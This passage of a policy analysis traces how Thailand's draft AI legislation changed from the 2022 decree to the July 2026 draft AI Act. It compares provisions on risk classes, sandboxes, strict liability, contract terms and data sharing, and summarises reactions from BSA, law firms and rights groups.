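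| Subject | 2022 draft decree | 2023 draft Act | 2025 draft principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited AI | Listed in the draft | None mentioned | Regulators to list |
| High-risk AI | Listed in an annex | Regulators could list systems for strict supervision | Regulators to list |
| Registration | Compulsory for high-risk AI | Voluntary, in return for benefits | None mentioned |
| Local representative | Foreign providers with Thai users | None mentioned | Foreign providers of high-risk AI |
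| AI sandbox | None mentioned | Yes, with possible waivers of law | Yes, with protection from penalties |
| Access to data | None mentioned | Sharing between state and companies | Text-and-data-mining exception; reuse of personal data in the sandbox |
| Contracts | None mentioned | Minimum terms and templates | Rules on contracts made by AI |
| Compensation fund | None mentioned | Yes | None mentioned |
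| Explanation and challenge | None mentioned | None mentioned | Under consideration |

Most of the restraints in the 2025 principles came from the 2022 draft decree, including the risk categories, logs, human oversight and local representatives. The decree was also an early source of the sectoral approach, since it would have exempted businesses whose own regulators had equally strict rules. The 2023 draft Act contributed the sandbox, the AIGC's support for business and the idea that regulators, rather than the drafters, would choose which systems to supervise.

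ETDA apparently dropped registration, the compensation fund and the minimum contract terms. Without the fund, a person harmed by AI would have had to rely on the rule that a human is always responsible. That rule helps only if the victim can find the person responsible, and the fund was meant for victims who could not. The copyright exception, the rules on AI-made contracts and the rights to explanation and challenge were new.

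### Whether support needs a statute

Tilleke & Gibbins report that ETDA could introduce most of the supportive measures without new legislation, but they do not specify which ones. The two they describe are poor examples. A copyright exception would presumably require a change to copyright law, and reusing personal data and protecting companies from penalties would both depart from existing statutes. The claim is more plausible for advice, guidelines, pilot projects and tests that break no existing rule.

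It also applies to much of the 2023 draft Act. ETDA was already running the clinic and its other sandboxes, and it could have published contract templates, data-sharing methods and voluntary standards on its own authority. An Act was needed for measures that changed someone's legal position, such as waivers for sandbox tests, minimum contract terms, the strict-supervision list and corrective orders. When ETDA let the draft lapse, businesses therefore lost less than the draft's title suggests, because most of what they would have welcomed was available without an Act.

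The main exception is the waiver. The Thaiger gives the example of autonomous vehicles, which the Transport Ministry's regulations did not accommodate. Advice from ETDA could not have made a test on public roads lawful. An Act could also have given the support a secure budget and obliged reluctant agencies to share data, although the summaries of the 2023 draft Act mention neither. The best argument for a promotional statute was that it could remove legal obstacles, but this required only a few sections, which could fit into a general AI Act.

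### The consultation of May and June 2025

ETDA presented the principles on 2 May and opened the consultation about a week later. MLex's *Thailand opens public consultation on revised AI regulatory framework* (2025) and Tilleke & Gibbins both give 9 June as the deadline, but the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert gives 23 June in *Electronic Transactions Development Agency closed consultation on Principles of Artificial Intelligence Act*. ETDA probably extended the deadline. The App Association, which represents small software developers, dated its *Comments of ACT* (2025) 18 June, and the Copyright Alliance filed its objections on 23 June.

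The digital economy ministry supported the principles. Its permanent secretary, Wisit Wisitsora-at, said the law should draw Thais into AI rather than put up a barrier, according to The Phuket News. ETDA received feedback from 80 organisations, including Google and Microsoft. The Thaiger reports general support for the balance between banning harmful uses and promoting innovation, but also doubts about whether sectoral regulators were ready to supervise AI.

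The doubts were serious because the design depended on those regulators. Financial regulators had made a start. The Securities and Exchange Commission had published a framework for AI in 2023, and the Bank of Thailand and the insurance regulator consulted on guidelines in 2025. Regulators in other sectors had less to build on, and UNESCO found that only 0.5 percent of Thai civil servants were technical staff. ETDA kept the approach anyway, and MLex's *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach* describes the 2026 draft AI Act as relying heavily on sectoral regulators.

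Touchapon Kraisingkorn, head of AI Labs at the Thai software company Amity, proposed that regulators classify systems by objective measures, such as the number of users and the potential damage. That would make their lists more consistent, though a count of users would miss a system that did grave harm to a few people. He also wanted lighter duties for small businesses, certified AI auditors, and an initial period in which labelling AI content would be voluntary.

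Some respondents thought the principles still gave people too little protection. Tun-atiruj (2025), in *Thailand's draft AI rules are 'too broad' and raise privacy concerns*, reports experts' complaints that the principles had no safeguards for medium-risk uses. The 2022 draft decree had put chatbots and deepfakes in a separate limited-risk tier. The 2025 draft principles kept a labelling duty for AI-generated content, but most of the other duties would have applied only to systems that a regulator had listed.

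According to *An intelligent approach to AI governance* (Leesa-nguansuk, 2025), ETDA planned to submit the principles to the Cabinet by the end of July 2025. Law firms expected a slower process. Tilleke & Gibbins predicted another public hearing on a revised draft, and Norton Rose Fulbright thought the work could run to late 2025. ETDA did not open its next consultation until 9 July 2026.

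## The draft AI Act of July 2026 and what it keeps

The 2026 draft AI Act turned the previous year's outline into a full bill. ETDA held a consultation on it from 9 July to 14 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Electronic Transactions Development Agency opened consultation on Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) and Baker McKenzie (2026). Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) instead dates the release to 2 July and mentions a hearing of about 30 days. The text probably circulated a week before the formal consultation began, since Tun-atiruj (2026) was already describing a copy obtained by the news service MLex on 7 July.

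### Scope and classes of AI

The draft would apply to anyone whose development or use of AI affects people in Thailand, including companies with no office there. It would exempt personal and household use, university research that an ethics committee has approved, and research and development before a system reaches the market. Royal decrees could add other exemptions.

Section 5 defines an AI system as a computer system "developed using artificial intelligence techniques" that produces outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. BSA objects that the draft does not define those techniques, and proposes the OECD's wording, which requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs. That would exclude conventional software that follows fixed rules.

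Baker McKenzie counts four classes of regulated AI:

- **Prohibited AI** includes systems that manipulate people subliminally, and systems that cause broad, unfair discrimination by processing irrelevant data. A committee could add other serious risks by announcement.
- **High-risk AI** means systems that a royal decree designates because they affect national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities.
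- **Licensed AI** means systems that a royal decree singles out for control before deployment. Tilleke & Gibbins explain that a decree could require a licence, registration or only notice to the regulator.
- **AI with transparency duties** includes chatbots, deepfakes and generative AI.

The summaries mention no express ban on social scoring or real-time biometric identification, both of which the 2022 draft decree would have prohibited. The committee could presumably ban them later.

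Providers of high-risk AI would have to make their systems fit for purpose, transparent, fair and subject to meaningful human control. Deployers would have to manage risks, assign capable people to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months and report unforeseen risks to the authorities. The duty to assign overseers fills one of the gaps that Netipatalachoochote and Pailler found in the 2022 draft decree. Foreign providers of high-risk AI would need a coordinator in Thailand.

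Developers of systems that generate or alter images, audio or video would have to embed machine-readable marks. People who publish AI-generated content on certain subjects, including elections, investments and the properties of food or drugs, would have to disclose its origin. Online platforms would have to check and label AI content, give users a way to report it and prepare an annual summary.

### The committee, liability and enforcement

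A committee responsible for national AI planning would settle much of the detail. Tilleke & Gibbins call it "forthcoming", but Digital Policy Alert describes an existing committee, presumably the National AI Committee that steers the action plan. Both would be right if the Act gave new powers to an existing committee.

Rajah & Tann Asia finds that the draft does not clearly name a single regulator, and expects sectoral regulators to write many of the rules. BSA refers to an "Office" that would issue guidelines and corrective orders. The Office could be ETDA or ONDE, since the Thai names of both begin with the word for "office".

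Section 62 would make companies jointly liable for damage even if they had not acted intentionally or carelessly. Tilleke & Gibbins list three defences: force majeure (an event beyond anyone's control), the victim's own conduct, and compliance with an official order. BSA counts only two, possibly because the draft puts two of the three under one number.

More importantly, the sources differ on which damage the section covers. Tilleke & Gibbins describes liability for AI-related damage in general, while BSA describes liability for damage arising from violations of the Act. On BSA's narrower reading, an injured person would still have to show that someone had violated the Act. BSA also complains that low-risk AI would face the same unlimited liability as high-risk AI, but its own reading weakens that complaint, because the provider of a low-risk system would have fewer rules to break.

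The regulator could order a provider or deployer to correct inadequate measures. With the minister's approval, it could also ask a court to suspend a service, stop a deployment or order a recall. If a provider did not comply, the court could order internet companies to block the system in Thailand. Requiring a court order would give companies some protection, since the 2025 draft principles would have let the agencies issue stop orders themselves. Fines would range from 1 million to 5 million baht. A large foreign company could probably absorb such a fine, and would have more reason to fear a block or an uncapped claim for damages.

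### What became of the 2023 measures

The table gives the nearest 2026 provision for each measure in the 2023 draft Act. ETDA prepared both drafts, but similar wording does not prove that the 2026 provision came from the 2023 draft. The evidence for continuity is stronger where ETDA also proposed the measure between the two drafts.

| 2023 draft Act | Nearest provision in the 2026 draft AI Act | Outcome |
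|---|---|---|
| Voluntary registration for benefits | Registration or licensing of designated systems | Dropped; the new provision has a different purpose |
| AI Clinic | None mentioned | Continues without the Act |
| AI sandbox | AI sandbox in regulated sectors | Kept |
| Data sharing | Infrastructure run by the Big Data Institute | Kept, with most detail in a separate bill |
| AI standards | Standards and certification | Kept |
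| Minimum contract terms | Mandatory terms for some suppliers | Similar method, different purpose |
| Guidance on risk assessment | Binding duties, with guidelines for high-risk AI | Much stronger |
| Strict-supervision list | High-risk and licensed AI | Similar, but needs a royal decree |
| Corrective orders | Corrective orders, then court action | Kept and extended |
| Compensation fund | Strict and joint liability | Dropped; liability helps some of the same people |
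| Protection of confidential information | None mentioned | Unclear |

#### Sandbox and data reuse

The sandbox is the provision most clearly carried over from the 2023 draft, since ETDA proposed one in 2023, 2025 and 2026. Tilleke & Gibbins describe the latest version as a framework for testing AI in regulated sectors. That focus makes sense because existing rules are more likely to prevent a company's test in those sectors. The summaries do not specify whether ETDA or another regulator could waive such rules, though the possibility of a waiver was the main attraction of the 2023 sandbox.

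The 2026 draft also has rules on data reuse. Digital Policy Alert classifies them, together with the sandbox, as data protection regulation, which suggests they concern personal data. They may continue the 2025 proposal to let sandbox companies reuse personal data for projects in the public interest. The summaries of the 2023 draft Act do not mention this permission, so this part of the sandbox probably dates from 2025.

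The exemption for research before release would limit the need for a sandbox. For example, the Chiang Mai start-up could develop its X-ray system in a laboratory without coming under the AI Act. It would need the sandbox mainly for tests in a working hospital, where medical and privacy laws would also apply.

#### Contract terms

The minimum terms in the 2023 draft were meant to keep AI contracts fair, but sections 48 and 49 of the 2026 draft would let the committee designate "contract-controlled AI businesses" that supply government agencies or critical infrastructure. The committee could prescribe contract terms on data processing, security, risk management, changes to the service and what happens after the contract ends.

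The new rules would therefore protect the state and essential services more than ordinary consumers. They would also be hard to avoid, because section 49 would treat the prescribed terms as part of the contract even if the parties left them out.

ETDA may not have taken this approach from its 2023 draft. The 2025 draft principles apparently had no minimum terms. Thailand's Consumer Protection Act is at least as likely a model, since it already lets a committee designate businesses as "contract-controlled" and add required terms to their contracts.

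BSA wants ETDA to delete both sections. It points out that critical infrastructure covers eight sectors, including banking and public health, so the rules could reach much of the technology that Thai banks and hospitals buy. It also objects that a company could be bound by terms it did not know about when it negotiated the contract. As a fallback, BSA proposes non-binding guidelines, which would resemble the contract templates of 2023.

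#### Risk assessment and supervision

The 2023 criteria for assessing risk were apparently guidance. The 2026 draft would impose duties on providers and deployers of high-risk AI, and the regulator could add guidelines in 13 areas, including bias, cybersecurity and complaints. Developers of generative systems and online platforms would also have to assess risks, even if no decree had classed their systems as high-risk. The 2026 measures resemble the 2022 draft decree more than the 2023 notification on risk assessment.

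The strict-supervision list has a closer equivalent in the 2026 draft. Under both drafts, the authorities would choose the systems after the law passed. The 2023 draft would apparently have let regulators make the list themselves. Under the 2026 draft, a sectoral regulator would have to consider a designation necessary, and the government would then have to issue a royal decree. This process would be slower, but one regulator would find it harder to surprise an industry.

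BSA fears that regulators will disagree about the same technology, and that a decree will cover harmless software because a hospital or power company uses it. It wants a single list of high-risk uses, such as deciding whom to hire or who may receive credit, healthcare or housing. Such a list would be more predictable, but it could miss risks that do not involve decisions about individuals, such as a fault in software that controls a power grid.

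#### Registration, standards and support

Companies would have registered under the 2023 draft Act to receive benefits, whereas under the 2026 draft they would register because a decree required it before deployment. The two kinds of registration have little in common except the name, and the closer precedent for the 2026 draft is the compulsory registration of high-risk AI in the 2022 draft decree.

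The 2026 draft keeps an incentive for volunteers, but in a different form. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, agencies that select projects for investment promotion could consider whether a company follows self-regulatory best practices. That could be worth more to a company than advice from the AI Clinic, depending on how much weight the agencies gave those practices.

The 2026 draft also covers standards and certification, which ETDA had included in its promotional law in 2023 and 2024. BSA wants companies that meet the standards to be protected from liability, or at least to be able to use compliance as evidence of care. Such evidence would not help much under section 62 as drafted, because a careful company could still be liable.

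The AI Clinic has continued without a new law. Spring News' *ETDA เปิดวิสัยทัศน์ปี 2570* (2026) reports that ETDA planned to turn the AIGC into an AI Governance Practice Center, with tools for assessing impacts and testing risks. Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026) reports that by November the new centre was advising organisations, training staff and monitoring AI risks and laws.

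#### Compensation

Strict liability would help some of the people ETDA designed the compensation fund to help. If the start-up's system missed a tumour and the patient could not tell whether the developer, the hospital or a cloud company was careless, the patient would not have to prove carelessness. Joint liability could also let the patient claim the full loss from any company that section 62 covers.

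But the patient would still need a defendant who could pay. Strict liability does not help if every company has a valid defence or if the developer is unknown, which is the situation the fund was meant for. The 2026 draft would give most victims a stronger claim than the 2023 draft Act, but it has no known provision for compensating the rest.

### The data-sharing bill

Most of the detail on data sharing is now in a separate proposal. The Big Data Institute, a Thai public organisation, consulted on its principles from 31 July to 31 August 2026. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Launches Public Consultation on Draft Data-Sharing Law* (2026) describes five kinds of sharing:

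| From | To | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Companies | On request, for research and development only |
| Government | Other agencies | On request, with a response within 90 days |
| Companies | Government | By ministerial order in an emergency |
| Companies | Consumers or third parties they authorise | Where a royal decree requires it |
| Companies | Other companies | By contract, with a non-binding framework |

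A company that wanted government data would apply to the institute, which would check the company's security, privacy and data governance before forwarding the request to the agency holding the data. If the company and the agency disagreed, a new committee chaired by the digital economy minister could make the final decision. If the data included personal information, the agency would have to remove identifying details, obtain consent or confirm another lawful basis for disclosure.

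This would give the start-up a better chance of getting X-rays from a state hospital than the 2023 draft Act did, because the start-up could take a refusal to the committee. However, the civil fines that Tilleke & Gibbins describe apply only to private companies. It is unclear what would happen to an agency that ignored the committee's decision.

The bill pursues much of the 2023 draft's aim, especially data sharing by the state, and adds a procedure for disputes. It would do less to create the trade in training data that Norton Rose Fulbright expected in 2023. Companies could still refuse one another's requests, though those providing data-sharing services could earn a voluntary trust mark. The bill covers data for many purposes besides AI, and nothing published shows that the institute based it on ETDA's draft.

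### Reactions to the 2026 draft

BSA supports a risk-based law but objects to many of the draft's binding provisions. One of its strongest objections is to section 50, which would let the committee require AI used by state agencies and critical infrastructure to process data in Thailand. The stated purpose is to protect "data of national importance", which the draft does not define. BSA argues that local processing would make the systems less secure because security software needs to compare threats from customers around the world. Its members sell such services from abroad, so they have an obvious interest in the rule. The argument is sound for threat detection but weaker for something like an archive of military records.

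BSA also criticises the timetable. Measures on launching AI products would take effect as soon as the Act was published, and those on risk control, supervision and serious incidents 180 days later. The 180 days could end before the government had issued the decrees and standards that companies needed to follow, which is hard to defend. BSA asks for 12 to 18 months after those rules are issued, though a shorter period might be enough for companies that already comply with the EU AI Act.

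Human rights groups had different priorities. The Active's *สร้างระบบนิเวศ AI ที่เคารพสิทธิมนุษยชน* (2026) reports that participants at a human rights assembly on 27 August discussed the draft as a way to assess risks and determine who is responsible for harm. Section 62, which BSA wants to remove, would help determine that responsibility.

Other commentators questioned whether Thailand needed a strict AI law soon. Post Today's *พชร เสนอ 4 ทางกำกับ AI* (2026) reported that Pachara Naripthaphan argued for using existing laws first and setting standards according to risk. He also wanted investment benefits to depend on what companies contributed to Thai skills and the local economy.

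Regulators were already using existing laws in this way. MLex reports that the privacy regulator urged organisations to improve their AI governance under the Personal Data Protection Act without waiting for new legislation. Tilleke & Gibbins reports that the consumer protection board had also issued rules on misleading AI-generated advertisements, including rules on disclosure labels. These steps make a new Act less urgent, but they do not provide strict liability or a general system for supervising high-risk AI.

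ETDA has not publicly answered these objections in any of the published accounts.

### The position in December 2026

The 2026 draft AI Act was still a proposal at the start of December, and published accounts had mentioned no revised text, summary of the comments or Cabinet approval. On 18 November, Post Today reported that ETDA was still pushing for the law and planned to set up a "Governance Sandbox".

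The government was also planning support for AI outside the bill. In September, it approved four strategies for its next two national AI plans, one for 2027 and one for 2028 to 2032. MLex's *Thailand advances national AI plans with cloud, governance sandbox strategies* (2026) lists a governance sandbox, a National AI Data Bank, a national AI cloud and help for Thai companies expanding abroad. The governance sandbox may be the one ETDA was planning in November. If so, some testing could begin before parliament votes, although tests that required waiving an existing statute would probably have to wait.

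ETDA must still review the comments, consult other agencies and revise the draft where necessary. The ministry would then ask the Cabinet to approve it in principle before it went through the ordinary legislative process. Rajah & Tann Asia reports that the law is generally expected to take between six and 24 months to pass and come into force. The shorter estimate looks optimistic, since ETDA's decree on digital platforms took about two years even without a vote in parliament.
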